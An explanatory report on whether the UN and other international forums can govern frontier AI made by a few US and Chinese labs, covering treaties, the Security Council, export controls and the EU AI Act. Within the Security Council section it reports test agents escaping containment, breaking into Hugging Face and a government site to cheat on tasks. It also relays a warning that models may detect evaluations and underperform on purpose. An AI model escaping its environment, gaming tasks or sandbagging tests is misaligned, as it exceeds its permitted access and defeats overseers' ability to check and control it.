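# Can international forums govern AI when a few private companies build the most advanced systems?

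## What would it mean for an international forum to govern frontier AI?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the work of training and releasing them. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, do nearly all of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. People in the field call them frontier labs, though they are businesses with customers and investors. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly run as agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

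Governments want some common say over frontier AI because its effects cross borders. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers works as well against a hospital in Manila as against one in Ohio. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists from every region, also finds that most countries rely on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. These concerns have led to calls for an international forum to set rules, with the UN as the obvious candidate. Whether a forum could do so depends on what counts as governing and who controls the technology.

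### A frontier that moves

The word "frontier" has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) records several usages. Some people mean any model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced ones, others reserve the term for models that could seriously threaten public safety, and a few regard the phrase as hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, define the frontier by comparison with the most advanced models, and that is roughly how the word is generally used. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or compute (the computing power used to train and run a model, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP).

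The vagueness does little harm in conversation, but a rule has to specify which models it covers. A compute threshold in FLOP is easy to write down, and outsiders may be able to check it, but it becomes outdated as engineers learn to get more out of the same machines. A capability test keeps up with the technology, but somebody has to run it before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and today that is usually the lab. If the frontier is defined as "the most advanced models", a rule may no longer cover a dangerous model once rivals overtake it, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

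"Superintelligence", a word often used in this debate, means a further-off kind of AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### What a lab decides for itself

Four decisions about a frontier model matter a good deal to people outside the company that makes it.

The lab decides how much compute to use, what data to train on, and which abilities to aim for. In the United States, it doesn't need anyone's permission to start training.

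Labs design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share, as the United Nations panel notes. The larger labs have written voluntary frameworks that set out how they will evaluate, monitor and control their models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But each lab sets its own danger thresholds, without a standard evaluation or outside check.

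Internal use is the least visible of these choices. A lab can use a new model for its own coding and research before anyone outside knows the model exists.

The last stage is release, when the lab chooses the date and the customers. It can give access to a few vetted partners, or sell access to anyone while keeping the model on its own servers. It can also publish the trained parameters, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone with the hardware run or alter it. No one can undo that step, and the UN panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none".

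American labs arguably no longer take all four decisions alone. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving a US government testing centre access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had by then completed more than forty assessments, but the access is voluntary and the centre has no permanent legal standing.

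The US government went further on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its best models. It used an export control, a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a licence. Anthropic responded by disabling two of the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every user, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request came under a review scheme that is officially voluntary, but OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

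By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement as "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, though the text of the framework was still unpublished. He asks whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with other governments. The answer would help explain a September report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), that the two companies might withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. The reluctance may have come from the companies or from Washington, but the result for the British testers is much the same.

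All of this concerns release and some of the testing. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes Andrew Curran's objection that the June measures slow how fast labs can release models but not how fast they train them. If Curran is right, the gap between what the public can use and what a lab has in-house will widen. The measures affected release, the decision outsiders can see most easily, but did not change training or internal use.

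### Where the models and the machines are

The UN panel's report counts both AI models and computing power, which people tend to conflate. China ranks second in both, but it is much closer to the United States in models. American institutions produced 59 "notable" AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies accounted for 91% of the total. The figures that headlines repeat are for computing power. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%.

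The hardware figures come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for systems that use AI chips and that had, on opening, at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of the day. They then added up the theoretical top speed of the machines in each country as of March 2025. The "top 500" in the panel's summary refers to the roughly 500 systems they found, not a complete ranking. Pilz and colleagues estimate that these systems make up only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and warn that one more large system could noticeably shift the distribution.

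The estimate of the American share is fairly reliable. Pilz and colleagues checked their country figures against other data and think them robust. *Geopolitics of AI*, a later study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used customs records and reached a similar result. It put 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public.

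The percentages measure where the machines are, not who owns them, who uses them or how good the resulting models are. A data centre in Virginia may belong to a foreign firm or serve customers in Paris. Ownership is at least as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The firm that trains a model is therefore often not the firm that owns the machines, and a rule could apply to either.

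Location may be the most useful thing to know for governance, because a government can send an inspector or a court order to a building on its own soil, including a company's headquarters. A lab's "home state" is the state where it is based and whose law and courts have the most direct authority over it. The home state is usually obvious, but Google DeepMind is harder to place because it operates from London and has an American parent company.

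### Kinds of forum, kinds of rule

A multilateral forum is a standing body or a recurring meeting in which many states negotiate or deliberate. It is universal if any state can join. In the summer of 2026, a closed forum and a universal one met within about six weeks (Brookings, 2026). The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, had frontier AI executives at its leaders' table in Évian, and the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Small-group agreements are rules that a limited set of states make among themselves, whether in the G7 or in a group of chip-producing countries. Some deals involve only two states, which in AI are nearly always the United States and China.

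Membership limits each forum in a different way. The UN can claim to speak for everyone, but most of its members have no frontier lab, and the UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The G7 includes the United States but not China, which is also home to frontier labs. A deal between the two countries would cover both but exclude everyone else affected by it.

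A rule is binding if international or national law obliges those it addresses to follow it. Pledges, declarations and recommendations carry no such obligation. The number of governments involved does not determine whether an agreement is binding, so a treaty among three governments can have more legal force than a declaration issued by all of them.

### Four conditions

The UN panel counted more than forty types of AI governance instrument, mostly at the level of individual companies, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Here, a rule counts as effective governance of frontier AI if it meets four conditions.

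- **It addresses frontier development.** A law on deepfakes can be a good law and leave the training of the next large model untouched. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went to the source of its problem, cutting the production of the gases that were thinning the ozone layer.
- **It reaches the labs.** Treaties bind states in the first place, so normally a home state has to turn the promise into a duty on the company. Airlines keep to internationally agreed safety standards because national regulators can ground those that don't.
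- **Someone can check it.** Verification means the ways in which one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the material at civilian nuclear plants and do not simply take the operator's word.
- **Breaking it costs something.** Port inspectors can hold a ship that violates the international pollution rules until the owner puts it right, and every day at the quay costs the owner money.

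A rule can meet some of these conditions and not others. A UN declaration on frontier training might address the right subject and meet none of the other conditions. The American testing agreements give officials access to the labs and something to examine, but they are voluntary, and a lab that withdrew would break no law. It might still lose contracts, lose access to chips or anger the government, and any of these could serve as a penalty in place of a fine.

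Checking compliance may be the hardest condition to meet for AI. The UN panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could underperform on purpose. If they did, even an honest lab would struggle to prove that it was complying.

Some critics think the UN could be bolder. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) faults the UN's scientific panel for describing the concentration of compute and talent without recommending any reform that would redistribute control. This is a little unfair to the scientists, whose mandate bars them from prescribing policy. The complaint applies better to the governments that wrote the mandate.

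The members of an international forum are states, but private companies build the most advanced AI. US and Chinese courts and officials have the most direct power over almost every frontier lab, and the two countries contain about nine-tenths of the computing power that researchers have been able to count. The UN's other 191 members can debate, draft and vote on rules, but they need either the two governments' acceptance or a way to make the rules work without it.

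## What can the United Nations do about AI today?

The Security Council is the only United Nations body that can give member states binding orders, and the United States and China can each block any such order. The rest of the organisation works through recommendations, research and persuasion. On AI, the UN has so far produced resolutions, reports and technical standards, and held many meetings. At one meeting in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international standards, and the American government answered that it did not want a global regulatory scheme.

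### Recommendations, orders and standards

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly's resolutions on a subject like AI are only recommendations. The Assembly has more power over the UN itself. It sets the budget, which members must fund, and can create new bodies. It could therefore set up and fund an office of AI inspectors, but it could not make any country let them in.

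The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the Charter, every UN member must carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Such a decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. The veto doesn't cover procedure, so a permanent member can't use it to keep a subject off the agenda. The Council can therefore meet repeatedly about a subject even when it has no prospect of reaching a decision.

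The Security Council has occasionally written something close to legislation. In resolution 1540, in 2004, it ordered every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar order about frontier AI is legally possible if the Council treats AI as a matter of international peace and none of its five permanent members vetoes the order.

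Much of the UN's technical work happens in specialised agencies, which are separate organisations with their own members and budgets. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is not legally binding. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and writes standards for communications equipment, also calls its standards "recommendations", and they bind a company only where a national law or a contract requires them.

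The ITU has nonetheless got closer to frontier models than most of the UN. In March 2025 it adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the standard's backers call it the first of its kind. They are now turning it into a working test system, in an effort led by a state-backed Chinese institute. Another ITU group, whose supporters include Huawei and the French and Korean governments, is working on ways to verify the identity of AI agents, which could help investigators find out whose agent broke into a system.

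Bilel Jamoussi, a senior official in the ITU's standards bureau, argues that standards are the most practical place to start because governments have agreed on so little else. Philippe Metzger, who runs another standards body, adds that meeting a standard can open markets to a company and make it easier to finance. That is a strong incentive for a firm that sells network equipment abroad, but a weaker one for the frontier labs, which have found customers and investors without any ITU certificate. Engineers can use a benchmark to measure a model, but somebody else still has to decide which result should stop a release.

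China has taken this work more seriously than its rivals have. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained in Geneva in July that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues have planned and organised for it. If the standards become important, Chinese institutions will have written a good share of them.

Few people inside the UN system expect binding rules soon. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told the same summit that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, as Stokel-Walker reports. He thinks this leaves the world with national laws that have effects abroad and company policies that apply to users everywhere.

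At the summit, the UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Its more than forty members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, but the American and Chinese governments are absent. The commission's task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, and it can't make rules. It is modeled on a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. After fifteen years of the broadband commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

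### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it, they committed to creating the UN's two newest AI bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about how to govern it. The General Assembly took almost another year to settle the terms, which it adopted by consensus in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

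The resolution created the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* explained before recruitment began that the panel would have two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the UN and also leaves policy to governments.

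The AI panel has less access to what it studies than the climate panel does. Any competent scientist can measure the atmosphere, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the lab lets them. The AI panel has no power to enter a lab or demand its records.

The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every government and to companies, academics and campaigners, but its mandate includes no power to make decisions. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, its purpose is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open and inclusive discussions.

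Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), so more than twenty UN members were absent. The session was still the first forum with a General Assembly mandate in which all governments could discuss AI governance with outside groups.

Their statements there differed widely. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to ground AI in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. Governments often called for some coordination of their rules, but according to EJIL: Talk!, they said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security.

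The recurring theme was how countries without an AI industry can get access to the technology and the expertise to set conditions on its use. EJIL: Talk! treats this as the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Governments without a lab of their own understandably prefer this subject, since a promise of computing power or training would bring them something within a few years. A rule on how OpenAI trains its next model would protect them too, but they have few ways to get one.

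The Dialogue produces a summary of what participants said, not a text that governments negotiate line by line. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026) explains that a second session will be held in New York in May 2027, and that the summaries of both sessions will then go into consultations where governments are supposed to agree on common priorities. Those priorities will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects to take place between October 2027 and August 2028.

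At the review, members could renew the panel and the Dialogue unchanged. They could also require the Dialogue to end in a negotiated text, or open talks on a legal instrument about AI. Or they could conclude that both bodies have failed and close them.

The more ambitious options would need a level of agreement the UN rarely reaches. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the Geneva summit that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Members did reach consensus on creating two bodies with no power over anyone, but they would find it much harder to agree on a text that cost some of them money or limited their freedom of action.

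### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the next in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's president chaired another in September 2025. The meeting that France scheduled for 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

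The immediate cause was a series of break-ins. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Bengio told the Council that the agents had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks.

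By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health-statistics site in June.

France held the Council's monthly rotating presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, decided that the incidents were serious enough for the Council to consider. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents Barrot's account, in which he writes that the incidents showed models acting outside the limits their designers had set, even though the companies had promised better security. He also thinks it would be naive to assume that governments have heard about every incident.

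ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists four questions from the organisers of a Security Council debate on AI: what risks AI poses to peace, how states and others should respond, what diplomacy could contribute, and how anyone could evaluate and verify models as quickly as companies develop them. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

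#### What the speakers asked for

Bengio asked for the most. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and later that it is safe to deploy. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and to require liability insurance. He also called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.

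These proposals would apply to training, which the American measures of June did not cover. Bengio did not say who would issue the licences or punish a lab that trained without one. His proposals also go well beyond what the scientific panel he co-chairs is allowed to recommend.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of his proposals. Altman also offered a principle for companies, that they should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, but he did not suggest who would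 judge the evidence.

His most quoted line was that the biggest decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them, but not all governments in the UN, or even all permanent members of the Council, are democratic and accountable.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made three proposals by video. He first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Second, he proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Third, he proposed common global tests for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for incidents that affect global security.

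The biological weapons ban would be the easiest of these for governments to sign and would require the least of them, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons. But it would cover only one use of AI, not frontier development as a whole. The verification proposal is harder, because states can't assess a model without some access to it. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. But he told the Council that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*.

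Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, drew a different lesson from it. He called for stronger standards on disclosing incidents and suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the detailed records of what an agent did. But he thought the greatest danger was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His remedy was wider use of open models, which Hugging Face's business depends on, so he also had a commercial interest in proposing it.

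He did have a good example, though. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, his company used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A rule that made every lab add strict safeguards might have left the defenders worse off, unless it gave them special access.

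All four speakers wanted better incident reporting. This is probably the most realistic item on their lists, because governments could adopt a reporting rule without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Even the United States was in talks with China that week about a notification system for serious incidents.

#### What the governments answered

On 22 September, the day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, took the same position in the Council. He said that governments can't govern a technology they don't understand, and that bodies like the Council should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise rather than set up a global regulatory scheme.

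Kratsios has a point about expertise, since most governments couldn't evaluate a frontier model if a lab gave them one. They could acquire that expertise through the shared evaluation systems Amodei proposes, which need not involve a global regulator. Kratsios's objection is stronger against Bengio's licences than against common tests or incident reports.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight given to development and security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposite, and they were opposite on whether the UN should have a role. But the phrases The Indian Express quotes from Fu would commit China to very little.

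Barrot wanted the most from the UN itself. In late August he had proposed that states evaluate models before deployment, monitor them afterwards and share information about incidents (Boursorama, *IA*, 2026). In the Council, he urged governments to write common rules within the UN framework and create a global governance mechanism (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed that governments could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster. His priorities, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), were rigorous testing, government access to what the labs are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. For Britain's next steps, he pointed to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and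 China, and is much smaller than the UN.

Russia, which also has a veto, wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Shang and Tan report that its deputy ambassador said any international dialogue should rest on consensus and take place between governments. Requiring consensus would let any participant block an agreement. Limiting the talks to governments might also exclude the labs, which hold most of the knowledge that governments lack.

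France had convened the meeting as a briefing. It ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Barrot has since called it the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which he said will take time but is irreversible. His claim that it is irreversible is hard to reconcile with the American position. Attention to AI has nonetheless grown quickly. In that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned it, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

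### The user's side and the maker's side

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, thinks all this activity misses where the important decisions are made. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, written for the opening of the Geneva Dialogue, he argues that the UN treats AI as something that arrives from elsewhere. It works on what he calls the demand side, where it tries to spread the benefits, watch the effects on society and write ethical guidance. He finds no meaningful UN presence on the supply side, where companies build, test and release frontier models. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a lab's work or evaluate a training run, and countries have no shared system for reporting incidents.

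His main example is the US government's decision in June to let only about a hundred American institutions regain access to Anthropic's best model. He writes that a single national administration made a decision in which people in every country had an interest.

Accascina is largely right about the facts. The strongest counterexamples are the ITU's benchmark and the scientific panel's September brief on how OpenAI's agents got out, but neither gives a UN official access to a lab. The Council meeting doesn't change much either. Barrot writes that he decided to summon Altman and Amodei, but they spoke as invited guests, and the Council had no practical means of compelling two American executives to attend.

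His criticism is less fair if he aims it at the UN's staff. The organisation works on access and training because most of its members ask for that, as the statements in Geneva showed. A secretariat that focused on examining labs would be neglecting the majority's wishes to do something the two most important states don't want done.

Accascina proposes that the UN form a small evaluation unit from its existing technical offices and invite the labs to give it the same voluntary access they give British and American testers. He asks why only two of the UN's 193 member states should have this assurance. He argues that the labs might also gain, because other governments would have less reason to demand their own tests.

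The plan's practical weakness is that a UN unit would start with less to offer the labs than national testers do, and would answer to a membership that includes the labs' foreign rivals. American testers work for the labs' home government, which can put pressure on a company that refuses them. Britain's testers may lose access to new models, even though Britain has a capable institute and a close alliance with Washington. A lab that wanted to cooperate with the UN might also need permission from the officials who restricted the release of its models in June. Accascina accepts that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in the idea, but he takes hope from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to create in the 1950s despite their nuclear rivalry.

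Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke argues that the Dialogue is valuable for its legitimacy, since the UN is the only platform where every country can help shape global governance. Many developing countries live with international tax and debt arrangements that others designed and that have proved painful to correct. They want to be involved in AI before the rules become difficult to change, even if early meetings produce little.

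He also counts the review path as a result in itself. The AI summits held since 2023 in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi ended in declarations and pledges whose effects are, in his words, "uneven and unclear at best". The Dialogue has a known path to a review at which governments can choose to negotiate. This difference is real but limited, because the same review could end the UN's work on AI. Legitimacy will also matter more if there is eventually a rule for it to support. At present it gives governments of countries without AI labs a say in a process that has no power over the companies.

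The timetable is the harder problem. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, observed after the Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Amodei told the Council that if AI keeps improving at its present pace, data centres will hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a year or two, possibly less. He may be wrong, and his company sells AI. But the review of the Compact could run until August 2028, and a treaty would take years more. If his estimate is even roughly right, such systems will exist before the UN's members decide whether to start negotiating about them.

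## How can a rule agreed between states bind a private company?

If governments agreed on a treaty about frontier AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would not be parties to it. Their home state would have to turn the treaty into a legal duty on them. Negotiators must settle a text, governments must sign and later ratify it, a legislature must pass a statute, and a regulator must apply the statute before the companies have to change anything. The rule can weaken or disappear at each step.

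The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how a rule agreed between states can bind a private company. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024, and legal scholars generally regard it as the first binding international treaty on AI.

### From treaty text to company

The final convention applies much less directly to companies than its early drafts did. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that the early ones covered AI activities by "public or private actors". The draft of July 2023 dropped that wording, and the final text places duties only on states. Some critics blame American influence, but the negotiations were confidential, so outsiders can't document which governments wanted the change.

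Under the final text, a state must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For every other company, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to the company or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* treats this choice as a blend of European and American priorities. The official explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could ratify the convention and claim to comply by citing company pledges.

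Stoyanova argues that states still have an obligation to regulate private companies, much as they do under European human rights law. She may be right, but the convention has no court to enforce that reading. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would probably cover most frontier training.

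By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. A signature obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Governments therefore get credit for supporting the treaty before they have to carry out its provisions. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) presents the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term for this, "expressive hard law", which means a text that has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal.

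The convention has stalled at ratification. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and as of May 2026 only the EU has ratified it. The EU isn't a member of the Council, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so unless that changes, the three will have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Portfolio attributes the delay partly to ordinary parliamentary and legal work. Governments may also hesitate because entry into force would start regular meetings of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how members carry it out.

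In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Biden administration signed this one, but the Trump administration seems very unlikely to send it to the Senate after what the president told the General Assembly in September.

Even a ratified treaty usually needs a statute before it affects a company. The EU, the only party to finish ratifying the convention, had already passed its AI Act in 2024. On ratifying, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through that Act, so it relies mainly on a law that it would have had anyway. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

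A regulator then has to enforce the statute. It needs people who understand the models, the right to inspect them, and penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. If the lab runs most of the tests and chooses which results to hand over, as frontier labs mostly do today, the regulator may end up checking the lab's paperwork rather than its models.

### When the home state refuses

A treaty doesn't bind a state that doesn't join it. If France and Brazil ratified a treaty on frontier training and the United States did not, OpenAI's legal duties in California would stay the same.

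Other countries could still pass laws about what OpenAI does to people on their territory. But international law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A French court could fine OpenAI and seize its assets in France, but it couldn't send officers to San Francisco to stop a training run. American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines.

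The home state's refusal therefore does more damage than a failure at any other step between the treaty and the company. If the United States never ratifies, the treaty misses most of the frontier labs, whereas Norway's absence would leave a much smaller gap. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, concluded that the concentration of expertise and compute in a few mostly American companies limits what the UN can regulate. They advised the UN to build norms and consensus rather than attempt technical regulation.

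In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke finds that the existing international instruments on AI all have limited scope, exclusive membership, a lack of enforcement or some combination of these. He adds that governments can draw on UN texts when they write their own laws. That could spread good rules even if the United States signed nothing, but each of those laws would face the same limit on enforcement abroad.

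### An order from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind states without their signing or ratifying a treaty. It did so in 2004 with resolution 1540, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology abroad. Older weapons treaties dealt mostly with what states did themselves, but resolution 1540 requires states to pass laws forbidding any "non-state actor" to make, acquire, possess, transport or use such weapons. States must also guard dangerous materials and control their export.

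The resolution's definition of a non-state actor includes any entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so it can cover a company. The United States must therefore already prohibit a lab from developing a biological weapon, with or without AI. But the resolution has no rule on how a lab should train or test a model that a customer might misuse.

Resolution 1540 also lets each state decide what counts as "appropriate effective" laws, and the committee that collects states' reports can't punish anyone. Some governments objected at the time that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else. Still, hardly any government wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, and no major industry stood to lose its business. An order to restrict frontier training, by contrast, would fall mainly on companies in the United States and China. It would bind both countries without ratification, but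 either government could veto it.

### Selling into a regulated market

Countries without a veto may still have customers the labs want. The EU's AI Act uses this leverage by applying to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

All such companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The makers of these models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

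The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The fining power is a few months old, so it is too early to judge whether the Commission will use it firmly.

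The Act gives the EU leverage over the release of models and some influence over training, because a lab that plans to sell a model in Europe has to keep records of how it made the model. The EU has much less leverage over a model that the lab uses only in-house, since the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act also excludes systems made solely for military, defence or national-security use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across the countries it studied.

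### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that many countries jointly use access to their markets to enforce minimum AI standards. States would set up an International AI Organization to write the standards, audit each country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them, and then certify the country. National regulators would deal with the labs. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

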